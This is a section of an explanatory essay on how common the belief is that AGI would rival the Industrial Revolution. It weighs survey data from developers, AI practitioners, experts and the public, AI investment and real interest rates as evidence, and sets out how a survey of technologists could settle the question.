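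### Software developers

Pollsters have probably surveyed developers about AI more than any other technologists, but mainly about the developers' own work. The policy think tank Rethink Priorities surveyed 1,963 Americans with programming backgrounds between January and March 2025 for *Adoption and uses of LLMs among U.S. tech workers*. It found that 91% had used a language model at work, about twice its estimate for the general public. Half used one for two hours a week or less.

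On average, the tech workers reported that language models had made them 22% more productive. Rethink Priorities warned that such impressions can be wrong, citing a study in which experienced developers thought AI had sped them up when it had slightly slowed them down. Even an accurate figure would only measure the effect of early 2025 tools, not what the workers believed about AGI.

DORA's *Survey Questions* (2025), the question list for a large annual survey of software teams, includes questions about how many AI models developers use at work and how far they have customised their tools. Evans's poll of newsletter readers was also about AI use. According to Robeco, 79% used AI daily, and nearly 48% said it let them do work they couldn't have done alone. These answers don't show whether the readers agree with Evans about the iPhone.

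Developers' mood seems to have worsened since then. In August 2026, ZDNET's *The top AI fear for 6000 tech pros isnt losing their jobs* reported that burnout was rising, optimism was falling, and the main fear was more work for the same pay. A tired engineer may think AI is overhyped, or that it is changing the profession faster than anyone can keep up with.

### Why approval doesn't measure size

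*Do as I Say, Not as You Do* (Loakman and Lin, 2026) compares the views of people who build AI with those of people who don't. It uses answers collected in 2025 from 76 AI practitioners in universities and industry and 212 members of the public. Respondents rated AI's current and long-term effects on society on a five-point scale, with the next ten years given as an example of the long term.

| | Negative now | Negative long-term | Positive long-term |
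|---|---|---|---|
| AI practitioners | 46% | 51% | 33% |
| Public | 83% | 77% | 10% |

About half of the practitioners therefore expected AI to do society more harm than good. This result reflects whether they approve of AI, but it doesn't show how large an effect they expected. Geoffrey Hinton, who expects an enormous effect and fears it, could give the same answer as someone who expects AI to do little except add low-quality content to the internet, and Hassabis could give the same answer as an enthusiast who expects only slightly better spreadsheets.

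In the HarrisX poll, 71% of voters saw the start of a new industrial revolution and 56% had a favourable view of AI. At least 15% must therefore have expected a new industrial revolution without viewing AI favourably.

Loakman and Lin's percentages are also uncertain. They recruited people through university email lists, social media, industry contacts and a survey-exchange site, and most respondents were European. Even a random sample of 76 would have a margin of error of about 11 percentage points. The long-term question was how respondents perceived AI's impact "to change", so some may have described a trend instead of an outcome.

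The Pew Research Center had found much more hope among experts in 2024. Loakman and Lin report that 56% of Pew's sample of more than 1,000 Americans who had published on AI expected a positive long-term effect, compared with 17% of the public. Researchers were more hopeful than the public in both studies, but the difference between 56% and 33% shows how much the result depends on who is surveyed.

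In Loakman and Lin's study, about 30% of the public sample, or some 64 people, worked in the technology industry but outside AI. Their answers did not differ significantly from those of the rest of the public, though with so few people the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. If the result holds more widely, the average technologist's hopes for AI may be closer to the general public's than to an AI researcher's.

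### Elon University's canvassing in 2023

An older survey covered a broader range of technology experts. For *A New Age of Enlightenment?*, Rainie and Anderson (2024) invited about 2,000 people whom Elon University had identified as experts on digital life, and encouraged them to share the survey link. Between 4 October and 6 November 2023, 328 people answered at least one question. Rainie and Anderson called the survey nonscientific. Among respondents who gave their main area of interest, only 9% were technology developers or administrators and 3% were entrepreneurs or business leaders, while 33% were professors or teachers and 14% were futurists or consultants.

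Most of the questions asked whether AI's effect on some part of life would be more positive or more negative by 2040. Only one answer option, "little or no impact," concerned the size of the effect. Just 1% chose it for job opportunities and 1% for the economy, compared with 27% for people's spiritual lives. But expecting more than a little impact is a very weak claim, since credit cards also had more than a little impact on the economy.

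Rainie and Anderson also commissioned an Ipsos poll of 1,021 American adults that October. The experts were more likely than the public to expect mostly good effects on healthcare (78% against 36%) and mostly bad effects on privacy (79% against 66%). They may have expected bigger changes, both good and bad. But part of the gap arises because only the public could answer "not sure".

About 45% of the experts thought it at least somewhat likely that scientists would agree by 2040 that AGI existed, and 49% thought it unlikely. About 48% thought it at least somewhat likely that AGI could one day threaten humanity's existence, though a person could agree with that wording, because it says "could", and still think the danger remote.

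The written answers sound much closer to the claim about fire. Many experts predicted that people would have to rethink what it means to be human, and that societies would have to replace major institutions. But only 166 people wrote an answer, and the question began from "the likely changes" that AI would bring, so someone who expected few changes had little to write about.

### The public's hopes and expectations

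Recent polls on whether Americans approve of AI have found mostly negative views. In March 2026, Quinnipiac University (2026) found more concern than excitement about AI, and a slight majority thought it was developing faster than they had expected. In a YouGov (2026) poll from late May, more people expected AI to harm the economy than to help it. The Annenberg Public Policy Center found that 57% expected a positive effect on medical research, but only 19% expected one on the economy. These answers don't show how large an effect people expect.

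A Swedish survey comes closer because it asked about specific large changes. For *When Will AI Transform Society?* (2025), Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza invited a random sample of 4,046 adults, and 1,026 replied between June and October 2024.

| AI will lead to … | Share who agreed |
|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 82.6% |
| A major increase in unemployment | 40.9% |
| A major improvement in living standards | 40.3% |
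| A major deterioration of democracy | 38.7% |
| Superintelligent machines beyond human control | 33.9% |
| Machines that do all types of jobs as well as humans | 28.4% |

More people expected uncontrollable superintelligence than expected machines that could match humans at every job, so some respondents' predictions must have been inconsistent. Most of those who expected machines to match humans at every job thought it would take decades.

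Fors Connolly and colleagues then used a statistical method to group respondents by their patterns of answers. About 47% were "optimists", who expected benefits and few harms, and 42% were "ambivalents", most of whom expected medical breakthroughs alongside unemployment, damage to democracy and uncontrollable AI. The other 11% were "sceptics", who expected little effect, good or bad. A poll on approval of AI would separate the optimists from many of the ambivalents, although both groups expected large effects, and it could group some ambivalents with the sceptics.

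People who rated their knowledge of AI as good had 2.8 times the odds of being optimists rather than sceptics, but their odds of being optimists rather than ambivalents were not significantly different from other people's. In this sample, rating one's knowledge of AI as good was associated with expecting AI to matter, and much less clearly with expecting it to be good. Engineers might follow the same pattern, although Swedes who say they know about AI are a much broader group, and a major medical breakthrough is far short of another Industrial Revolution.

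## What investment and market prices imply

Investors lose money when they are wrong about AI, so their investments are harder to dismiss as a sales pitch than executives' public statements. But investors can have many reasons to spend or lend, and most don't depend on whether AI will rival the Industrial Revolution.

### How much the largest companies are spending

Five American companies (Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle) account for most spending on AI data centres. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) finds that their combined capital spending rose from $155 billion in 2022 to $381 billion in 2025. For 2026, Amazon planned about $220 billion, Alphabet up to $205 billion, Microsoft about $170 billion and Meta up to $145 billion, Fortune reported in October. With Oracle included, *Financing the AI Buildout* (Van Nieuwerburgh, 2026)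 projects a total above $800 billion, which would exceed what their operations bring in for the first time.

As of late October 2026, the companies had also committed to spend more than $3 trillion in future years by Bloomberg's count, according to The Next Web's *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out*. That total includes leases of up to 30 years and some items unrelated to AI, so it can't be compared with a single year's national income.

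The table compares annual spending with that of earlier American booms. The railway figure comes from the historian Ahamed's *The AI spending boom terrifies me* (2026). Van Nieuwerburgh made the projection to 2032, and the other figures are Wachter and Wachter's.

| Boom | Share of US GDP |
|---|---|
| Railways, 1870s | 2–3% |
| Telecommunications, late 1990s (peak) | about 1.5% |
| AI, 2025 | 1.2% |
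| AI, 2026 (forecast) | 2.4% |
| AI, 2027 (estimate) | 3.4% |
| AI, average for 2025–2032 (projection) | 3.6% |

AI spending has therefore passed that of the telecommunications boom and is within the range of the railway boom. The yearly AI figures are somewhat too high, because they compare the companies' worldwide spending with American GDP and include spending on warehouses and offices. The projection to 2032 assumes that developers will complete data centres drawing 183 gigawatts, at about $41 billion per gigawatt. Columbia Business School reported an earlier version of Van Nieuwerburgh's estimate, which was 2.8%.

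A technology can attract spending on this scale without being as important as fire. The telecommunications boom helped build the internet, which Silver puts at level 8, yet many investors in the boom lost their money.

### Why heavy spending fits many beliefs

Suppose a company is deciding whether to spend $100 billion on data centres. Its executives might believe any of the following:

- The data centres will earn $120 billion, an ordinary profit.
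- There is a 10% chance that AI will transform the economy and the data centres will earn $1.2 trillion. Otherwise they will earn nothing.
- The data centres will earn only $80 billion, but without them the company would lose $50 billion of existing business to rivals.

The expected return is $120 billion under each of the first two beliefs. Under the third, the company loses $20 billion by building and $50 billion by not building. Executives could therefore approve the same project under all three beliefs, although only the second involves a transformation, and even then they give it a 10% chance. Van Nieuwerburgh cites research showing that competition for future profits can produce exceptionally large investment under great uncertainty.

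Wachter and Wachter estimated how much growth the companies' plans require, assuming that companies invest until the last dollar just breaks even. To justify the spending expected in 2027, productivity in the AI sector would have to rise about 2.7-fold. But that sector made up only about 3% of the economy before the boom, so the gain would make GDP 5% larger by 2030. By comparison, they say British output per person rose 70% between 1760 and 1840.

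Their model also includes a 50% chance of another jump of the same size in each of two years. Two more jumps, which would then have a 25% chance, would make GDP 58% larger, close to the British gain in a fraction of the time. However, Wachter and Wachter chose the 50% to represent maximum uncertainty, so it is not evidence of what the companies believe.

*Financing the AI boom* (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026) describes how companies increasingly pay for data centres with debt. A lender charging 6% interest earns the same 6% whether AI proves as important as the internet or as important as fire. It only needs to expect repayment, and it often relies on a long lease signed by a large technology company. These loans are therefore even weaker evidence of belief in a new Industrial Revolution than the companies' own spending.

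### The interest-rate test

The economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish proposed a more direct test in a January 2023 blog post, which they expanded into *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023). It uses the real interest rate, which is what lenders earn after inflation. Bonds whose payments rise with inflation make this rate easy to observe. The argument has four steps:

1. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, because an extra dollar is worth more to them now than it will be later.
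2. People who expect to die soon also have less reason to save.
3. If enough people save less and borrow more, borrowers must offer higher real interest rates to attract the remaining savings.
4. So if investors expected AI to bring either enormous growth or human extinction within 30 years, 30-year real interest rates would already be high.

Share prices are harder to interpret. Extinction would make shares worthless. Rapid growth would raise companies' profits, but it would also raise interest rates, which would make future profits worth less today.

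The standard formula for the real interest rate is

r = ρ + σg

Here r is the real interest rate, g is expected growth, ρ measures how much people prefer the present to the future, partly because they might die, and σ measures how strongly they want to even out their consumption over time. Chow and colleagues set ρ at 1% and σ at 1, so growth of 2% gives a real rate of 1% + 1 × 2% = 3%. The table applies the same values to faster growth.

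| Expected growth | Real interest rate |
|---|---|
| 2% | 3% |
| 2.8% (rises by as many points as in industrial Britain) | 3.8% |
| 7.6% (rises by the same ratio as in industrial Britain) | 8.6% |
| 30% ("explosive" growth) | 31% |

Chow and colleagues designed their test for annual growth of 30%, far more than the Industrial Revolution produced. If investors expected AI to add as many percentage points to growth as industrialisation did, the real rate would rise by only about 0.8 points. The American 30-year real rate rose by two points in 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attributed much more to inflation, the war in Ukraine and central banks than to AI. Investors could therefore expect AI to raise growth as much as industrialisation did, and the test could easily fail to detect it.

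Uncertainty further weakens the signal. In a fuller model, Chow and colleagues assumed that transformative AI would have a 15% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise raise growth to 30%. They then calculated how much different forecasts should raise the 30-year real interest rate.

| Chance that transformative AI arrives | Rise in 30-year real rate, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 |
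| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 |

At the end of 2022 the actual real interest rate was 1.6%, and real rates in Chow and colleagues' data had never exceeded 5%. They concluded that investors gave very little probability to transformative AI within ten years. This is good evidence that bond investors as a group did not share the shortest forecasts. But if believing there is a one-in-ten chance counts as holding the view, the test can't show whether they held it, because an effect of half a percentage point is hard to separate from other influences on interest rates.

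The formula has some support. In data from the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, Chow and colleagues found that higher real interest rates tended to precede faster growth. But the data cover only a few decades and include no growth close to 30%, and several earlier studies found a weak or negative relationship.

### What rates show now

Real rates have risen a good deal since then. The American 10-year rate was 1.843% at auction in November 2025 (Tipswatch, *10-year TIPS reopening auction gets real yield of 1.843% to lukewarm demand*, 2025). It reached 2.653% in September 2026, the highest at any such auction since 2008, as Yang Chen of the Chinese news site Wallstreetcn reported. The 30-year rate reached 2.973% at an auction on 20 August 2026 (Tipswatch, *30-year TIPS reopening gets real yield of 2.973%*, 2026).

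The 30-year rate had therefore risen by nearly 1.4 percentage points since the end of 2022. In Chow and colleagues' model, that is slightly more than the effect of a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2043. But the rise has more ordinary explanations, so it would be a mistake to attribute it to expectations about AI. Tipswatch attributes it mostly to the inflation shock from the war in Iran, along with heavy borrowing by governments and companies. CBS News' *Why the bond market is freaking out* also cites inflation, which could force the US Federal Reserve to raise interest rates.

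*Is It Real?* (Chinn, 2026) finds that most of the increase in 10-year yields since February 2026 was in real rates, so higher expected inflation alone can't explain it. AI could be partly responsible. Companies are borrowing to build data centres, and that demand for money can raise interest rates even if nobody expects AI to make them rich or kill them.

### Bond yields around model releases

Because many things affect the level of interest rates, Andrews and Farboodi (2025), in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, looked at how rates changed when investors received news about AI. They chose 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. For each date, they compared American government bond yields from 30 trading days before the release to 30 trading days after it.

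Under the simple formula, yields should rise if model releases make investors expect faster growth. Instead, long-term yields fell around the releases, by an average of more than 0.1 percentage points for some bonds. Andrews and Farboodi divided the releases by whether forecasters on Metaculus moved their predicted date for general AI earlier or later. The fall was concentrated around the 17 releases after which the date moved earlier, and was small and statistically insignificant around the other 13.

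To check whether this could be chance, Andrews and Farboodi repeated the analysis 5,000 times with random dates from the same years. After allowing for the number of bonds tested, the result for all 30 releases was statistically significant over 15 trading days on either side of a release, but not over 30 days on either side. The results for the 17 "faster" releases were stronger. Dropping any single release left them significant, but dropping certain groups of two or three did not.

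The simplest model, taken literally, implies that each release lowered expected growth by about 0.05 percentage points a year, or about 1.5 points across all 30 releases. Alternatively, each release could have made investors think extinction or extreme abundance less likely. Neither seems a natural response to better AI, so economists have proposed other explanations.

One objection is that the gains from AGI may go to a few people. In a model by the economist Caleb Maresca, described in Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026), AGI raises growth from 2% to 11% while the interest rate on safe bonds falls to near zero. This can happen if shareholders get the gains while the people who buy safe bonds expect to earn less from their work. Chow and colleagues had anticipated a version of this objection. They replied that asset prices roughly reflect investors' views weighted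 by wealth, so the few who became rich would largely set the interest rate. They also argued that 30% growth would have to benefit most people. The first reply is less convincing if rich people save most of what they gain, since their savings would push rates down.

The economists Howard Kung, Hanno Lustig and James Paron offer a more optimistic explanation in The Two Cents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*. If AI makes the economy grow faster, the American government can repay its debt more easily, and investors will accept a lower return on its bonds. But Andrews and Farboodi found that the price of insurance against an American default changed little around the releases. It should have fallen if this were the main reason.

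Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that growth "is not really one thing", since it can mean more of the same goods or goods that nobody could buy before. Someone who expects AI to produce a drug that adds twenty healthy years to life has a good reason to save for it. People can also save in case the boom never comes. In Wachter and Wachter's model, this is why the safe interest rate rises by only about half a point, even though expected long-run growth is about 7% a year.

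Investors who expect an enormous change could therefore buy or sell long-term bonds, depending on which of these explanations they believe. PIMCO, a large bond manager, argues that AI may lower real rates over the medium term even if it raises growth. Low rates are thus weaker evidence that investors don't expect transformative AI than they seemed in 2023.

Andrews and Farboodi conclude that investors take the possibility of transformative AI seriously. They define transformative AI as AI with a large and lasting effect on living standards, including through the risk of extinction, which is a looser standard than matching the Industrial Revolution. A change of a tenth of a percentage point in bond yields suggests that AI news matters to bond investors, but they could react the same way to a technology as important as electricity.

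### Why prices reveal little about technologists

Bond prices depend on pension funds, banks, insurers and foreign governments, and few of their money managers build technology. Many of these investors have never needed an opinion about AGI. A technologist who thinks they are wrong can bet against them by selling borrowed long-term bonds, which become cheaper to buy back if interest rates rise. Chow and colleagues report that the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano has publicly said he made this kind of bet.

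One researcher's bet is too small to move the market for American government debt, of which private investors held about $17 trillion. Larger investors would have more influence, but prices could move against them for years before they were proved right, and they might run out of money first. Winning the bet might also do an investor little good, because nobody can collect if AI kills everyone, and the money matters much less if AI makes everyone rich. People can therefore believe firmly in transformative AI and still see little reason to bet on it.

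Company spending involves more technologists, but only a few of them make the decisions. Rank-and-file engineers at Microsoft have no vote on the company's $170 billion budget, so it doesn't show whether they think AI will matter as much as fire or only about as much as spreadsheets.

Suppose technologists own 1% of the wealth invested in bonds and all of them are certain that growth will soon reach 30%, while all other investors expect 2%. If bond prices reflect investors' average forecast, weighted by wealth, expected growth is 0.01 × 30% + 0.99 × 2%, or 2.28%. By the simple formula, the technologists' belief would raise the real interest rate by 0.28 percentage points, about a third of the rise in the 10-year rate between November 2025 and September 2026.

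## What a survey would need to settle the question

Researchers could use existing methods to put a precise version of the claim to a representative sample of technologists. They would have to word the questions carefully, but getting answers from people who ignore the first invitation would be harder.

### Whom to ask

Researchers would need a list of the people they want to learn about, so that they could invite a random sample and count how many declined. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman and colleagues, 2022) surveyed people who work on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. It defined its population precisely, as everyone who had co-authored at least two papers at the field's main venues in three years. But it recruited mostly by advertising, and 37% of respondents had heard of the survey on Twitter. People in the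 United States made up 58% of respondents but only 35% of the members of the field's professional association.

No list of all technologists exists. Researchers could assemble one from people who have published AI papers, the staff of a random sample of technology employers and the partners of investment firms. They should then sample each group separately, as a stratum. If staff at the leading AI companies make up 2% of the profession, a simple random sample of 300 technologists would include about six of them, too few to estimate their views reliably.

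Inviting enough people to get 300 answers from each stratum fixes that, but the researchers must then weight each stratum by its share of the population. In the earlier example, where 70% of AI company staff and 15% of everyone else held the view, the unweighted average of two equal samples would be 42.5% instead of the true 16.1%.

### The threshold and the questions

Before sending any invitations, the researchers should publish what they will count as an outlier. One reasonable rule is that people hold the view if they give it at least a 50% chance of being right. The view is then an outlier if fewer than 10% of technologists hold it, a minority view if 10% to 25% do, and an ordinary opinion if more than 25% do. Someone could also defend an outlier cutoff of 5% or 15%.

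The survey should ask for probabilities instead of agreement. A reader of *Survey of NLP Researchers*, a post by one of the survey's organisers, pointed out that the word "plausibly" in Michael and colleagues' statement about the Industrial Revolution could cover a chance as low as 1%. The 73% who agreed also include people who chose "weakly agree", which the instructions recommended for anyone who leaned even slightly towards agreeing.

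The survey should also keep AGI apart from AI in general. Of Michael and colleagues' respondents, 23% thought a change on that scale was plausible but did not think AGI should be a significant priority for their field. Michael and colleagues deliberately left AGI undefined, because some respondents would have objected to any definition. That suited a survey about controversies, but here it would let people answer about different machines. The Forecasting Research Institute's two-part test, which covers both performance and cost, would do as a definition. The questions could then read:

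1. Suppose somebody builds AGI. What is the chance that AI's effect on human life will eventually be at least as large as the Industrial Revolution's?
2. Suppose somebody builds AGI. What is the chance that, within 50 years, AI will have made average income per person at least twice what it would have been without AI?
3. Suppose somebody builds AGI. What is the chance that AI's effect on human life will eventually be at least as large as that of the control of fire?
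4. What is the chance that somebody will have built AGI by the end of 2040? By 2060? By 2100?
5. What is the chance that AI of any kind will have had an effect as large as the one in question 1 by each of those dates? As large as the one in question 2?
6. Of every 100 people in your line of work, how many will answer question 1 with a chance below 10%? From 10% to 49%? From 50% to 89%? 90% or more?

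Question 2 describes the Industrial Revolution by its measured effect. Britain's faster growth between 1822 and 1913 left income per person about twice as high as the old trend would have. To double income relative to trend in 50 years, AI would have to add about 1.4 percentage points to annual growth. A technologist who answers 80% to question 1 and 15% to question 2 may be using "Industrial Revolution" loosely, or may expect changes that income doesn't capture. A similar question about work, based on the 25-percentage-point fall in farming's share of British workers between 1759 and 1911, would help distinguish these explanations. No one has measured fire's effect, so researchers can only ask about it by name.

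Small changes in wording have moved earlier forecasts by decades, so a random half of respondents should see question 2 before question 1. The researchers should also test the questions before the survey, as AI Impacts does, by having test respondents say aloud what they think each question means as they answer it. That would show whether people picture British cotton mills in 1800 or the whole modern world when they read "Industrial Revolution".

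Finally, the researchers should publish each person's answers, with names and employers removed, because an average probability doesn't show how many people hold a view. Two technologists might both give a 20% chance of an effect that large by 2060. One may hold the conditional view but doubt that AGI will exist by then, while the other expects AGI but doubts that it will matter so much. Readers can't tell the two apart without seeing each person's answers to questions 1, 4 and 5 together.

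### What 300 answers can show

Suppose 300 technologists in a stratum answer, and 40% of them hold the view. If they are a random sample, the margin of sampling error at the usual 95% level is

1.96 × √(0.40 × 0.60 ÷ 300) = 0.055

or about 5.5 percentage points either way. The true share would then probably lie between 34.5% and 45.5%, which is precise enough for any of the thresholds above. With 1,200 answers the margin would be 2.8 points, but the extra precision would rarely change the verdict.

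This calculation assumes that the people who didn't answer resemble those who did. If 15% of those invited reply, researchers must invite 2,000 people to get 300 answers. Of those 300, 120 hold the view and 180 don't, but the researchers don't know what the other 1,700 think. If none of the 1,700 hold the view, the share among everyone invited is 120 ÷ 2,000, or 6%. If all of them do, it is 1,820 ÷ 2,000, or 91%.

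Horowitz and Manski (1995) showed that researchers usually can't narrow such a range without making assumptions they can't test. A bigger survey with the same response rate doesn't help. With 20,000 invitations, the range would still run from 6% to 91%.

Pollsters seldom report the uncertainty that comes from people who don't respond. Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, calculated it for a *New York Times* and Siena College poll of 1,532 American voters before the 2024 presidential election. The usual method gave Donald Trump 54.4% of the two-party vote, give or take 2.5 points. But only about 1.4% of the people the pollsters tried to reach had answered. When Dominitz and Manski allowed for any possible opinion among the rest, they got 50.1%, give or take 49.3 points.

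The same arithmetic applies to Michael and colleagues' survey. About 5% of the population responded, so the share of all NLP researchers who would have agreed could be anywhere from roughly 4% to 99%. Nobody seriously believes either extreme, but ruling them out requires a judgement about the researchers who didn't respond.

### Learning about the people who don't reply

The most direct remedy is for the researchers to pick 200 of the 1,700 non-responders at random, telephone them and offer them much more money. If 140 of them then answer and 35 of those hold the view, the share among the 200 is between 17.5% (if none of the 60 who still refuse hold it) and 47.5% (if all of them do). Applying those figures to all 1,700 and adding the original 300 responses gives a range of 21% to 46% for everyone invited. Sampling error would widen this range by a few points at each end, but it would still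 be entirely above the 10% threshold.

AI Impacts has suggested a related method, which is to pay some respondents far more than its usual $50 and see whether their answers differ. Say a random group of invitees gets an offer of $500, 45% of them reply, and 30% of those hold the view. The $50 group had a 15% response rate and 40% agreement. If everyone who would reply for $50 would also reply for $500, the extra money brought in another 30% of invitees, and the share of them who hold the view is

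(0.45 × 0.30 − 0.15 × 0.40) ÷ 0.30 = 0.25

So in this example, reluctant people are less likely to hold the view than eager ones, and the 40% was too high. Asking people why they declined is cheaper but works badly. When AI Impacts tried it in 2024, only about a dozen people out of tens of thousands responded.

A third approach is to state an assumption about how much non-responders differ from respondents. If the difference is at most 10 percentage points, the range shrinks to between 31.5% and 48.5%.

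| What the researchers know or assume | Possible share holding the view |
|---|---|
| 15% reply, 40% of them agree | 6–91% |
| $500 offer: 45% reply, 30% of them agree | 13.5–68.5% |
| Follow-up of 200 non-responders, 140 of whom answer | 21–46% |
| Non-responders differ by at most 10 points | 31.5–48.5% |

*Sampling error would widen every range slightly.*

Records of who declined are also useful, but less so than pollsters often assume. Suppose the 2,000 invitations went to 1,000 academics and 1,000 company employees. 200 academics replied, of whom 30% agreed, and 100 employees replied, of whom 60% agreed. Overall agreement is 40%, but employees are under-represented, and counting the groups equally raises the figure to 45%. That is a better estimate only if the employees who answered resemble the 900 who didn't. Dominitz and Manski show that weighting doesn't narrow the range of possible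 results at all when nothing is known about non-responders' opinions, so the range here would still be 6% to 91%.

Records of who responded are more useful when it is also known how opinions differ between groups. In 2023 AI Impacts found that women took part at about 66% of the average rate, and that those who did generally expected less extreme outcomes, good or bad. Women were only about a tenth of the population, so the bias was small. People who had done their undergraduate degrees in Asia were also less likely to reply, but they expected human-level AI sooner, so their lower response rate would have biased the results in the other direction.

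### What technologists think their colleagues believe

In Question 6, respondents estimate their colleagues' answers because a view can seem extreme in a profession where many people hold it. Social psychologists call it pluralistic ignorance when members of a group systematically misjudge what their peers think. *A century of pluralistic ignorance* (2023) describes an early example from American student fraternities. Most White members privately had no objection to admitting racial minorities but kept voting to exclude them, because each thought most of the others objected.

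When people misjudge what their peers believe, it is often because the group's most visible members are unrepresentative. At Vassar College around 1970, students overestimated how liberal their peers were, apparently because the most liberal students and staff were also the most vocal. Chief executives are the most visible technologists, so engineers might similarly overestimate how many of their colleagues agree with Demis Hassabis.

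The best available evidence suggests that NLP researchers in 2022 thought the view was less common than it was. Michael and colleagues asked respondents to predict how many of their peers would agree with each statement. On average, they predicted 57% agreement with the one about the Industrial Revolution, but 73% agreed. They made a larger mistake in the other direction when they overestimated support for the claim that existing methods, with enough data and computing power, could solve practically any important problem in their field. They predicted 47% agreement, but only 17% agreed.

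Part of the 16-point gap may be an artefact of guessing, because people who have no idea tend to answer near 50%, which pulls the average prediction towards the middle. In both cases, the prediction was closer to 50% than the true figure was. Respondents who said they were completely confident in their predictions made the largest errors on average.

People's own opinions also affect their guesses about what others think. Bursztyn and Yang (2022), in *Misperceptions About Others*, analysed 434 sets of such guesses and found that misperceptions were widespread, and much larger when people were judging a group they didn't belong to. An engineer at a bank may therefore have a fair idea of what other engineers at banks think but a poor one of what people at OpenAI think, so it would be worth asking respondents about both groups.

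The researchers need each person's own opinion as well as their prediction of what colleagues think, because an engineer who says half of her colleagues hold the view may or may not hold it herself. titotal recommended the same separation for the Forecasting Research Institute's faulty question about rapid progress, with one question about panelists' own probabilities and other questions, which the institute could score, about how the panel would vote.

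### Paying for honest answers

Nobody can check whether a technologist who answers 70% to question 1 believes it. An employee of an AI company might exaggerate out of loyalty, and an academic might understate the chance to avoid sounding naive. Most people will answer without much thought, because a careless answer has no consequences for them.

Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a way to reward honesty when nobody knows the right answer. Respondents choose an answer and predict how many others will choose each one. Each answer then earns a score:

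score = log (actual share who chose the answer ÷ average predicted share)

If 40% of technologists say they hold the view and the average prediction (a geometric mean) is 30%, that answer scores log(40 ÷ 30), or about 0.29. The opposite answer, which 60% give against an average prediction of 70%, scores about −0.15. The respondents with the highest scores win money.

The method depends on people treating their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Suppose a believer thinks 45% of her colleagues agree with her. She knows that doubters will guess lower, perhaps 20%, so she expects the average prediction to fall between 20% and 45%. She therefore expects her honest answer to be more common than people predicted, which means it should score well. A doubter can reason the same way about the opposite answer. The method therefore gives people with unusual opinions no reason to hide them,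 whereas paying people for agreeing with the majority would.

*Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum* (Weaver and Prelec, 2013) tested the method on 133 people. Participants said which items on a list of names and terms they recognised, without knowing that a third of the items were made up. One group learned that the top third of scorers would win $25 each, while in the other group a random third would win. The group whose prizes depended on scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items and about as many of the real ones. This held even when they could earn an extra ten cents for every item they said they recognised.

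A survey about AGI would be a harder test because many technologists may have no settled opinion to report, whereas recognising a name is a simple matter of fact. The theory also assumes that people reason about probabilities much more consistently than they do, and it allows stable outcomes other than honest answering. Someone determined to influence the headlines could easily give up a chance at $25. The scheme would probably be better at making people think before answering than at catching liars. In the experiment, participants playing for high scores spent nearly a minute longer on the questionnaire.

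### Results for and against the label

With the thresholds above, these results would support calling the view extreme:

- After the follow-up, the highest possible share of technologists who give question 1 at least a 50% chance is below 10%.
- The share is above 10% for question 1 but below 10% for question 2, which would make the measured claim extreme even though the slogan is not.
- The view is common at the leading AI companies but below 10% in every other stratum, which would make it extreme outside those companies.

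These would count against the label:

- After the follow-up, the lowest possible share for question 1 is above 25%.
- The share is above 25% for question 2 as well, so that believers can't simply be using the name loosely.
- Most strata have a share above 25%, including engineers who don't work on AI.

The survey could also find that more than a quarter of technologists hold the conditional view in question 1, but fewer than a tenth expect the change by 2040. In that case, it would be ordinary to think that AGI would matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, but extreme to think that AI will matter that much by 2040.

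Showing that the view is rare would be harder than showing that it is common. With a response rate of 15%, the true share could be as high as 85% even if no respondent holds the view. Suppose 5% of respondents hold it, both in the first round and among the 140 people who answer the follow-up. The true share could then be anywhere from 4% to 29%. To conclude that it is below 10%, the researchers would have to assume that fewer than about a quarter of the people who never answered hold the view. That assumption is reasonable, since it allows them to be nearly five times as likely to hold the view as those who did answer, but the researchers should state it in advance.

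### Why growth figures can't decide it

Economic statistics will eventually show whether the believers were right, but not how many there were. Alfred Wegener was right that the continents move, yet most geologists rejected his theory of continental drift for decades after he proposed it in 1912. Common views can also be wrong, as when the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected AI to take until 2030 to reach a mathematics score that it almost certainly passed in 2026.

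Researchers would need to collect technologists' answers before the outcome is known. If incomes in 2060 are twice what they would have been without AI, many technologists will probably remember having expected it, even if they didn't. Researchers should also repeat the same questions every year or two, because a view that 8% of technologists hold in one survey could be common by the next.
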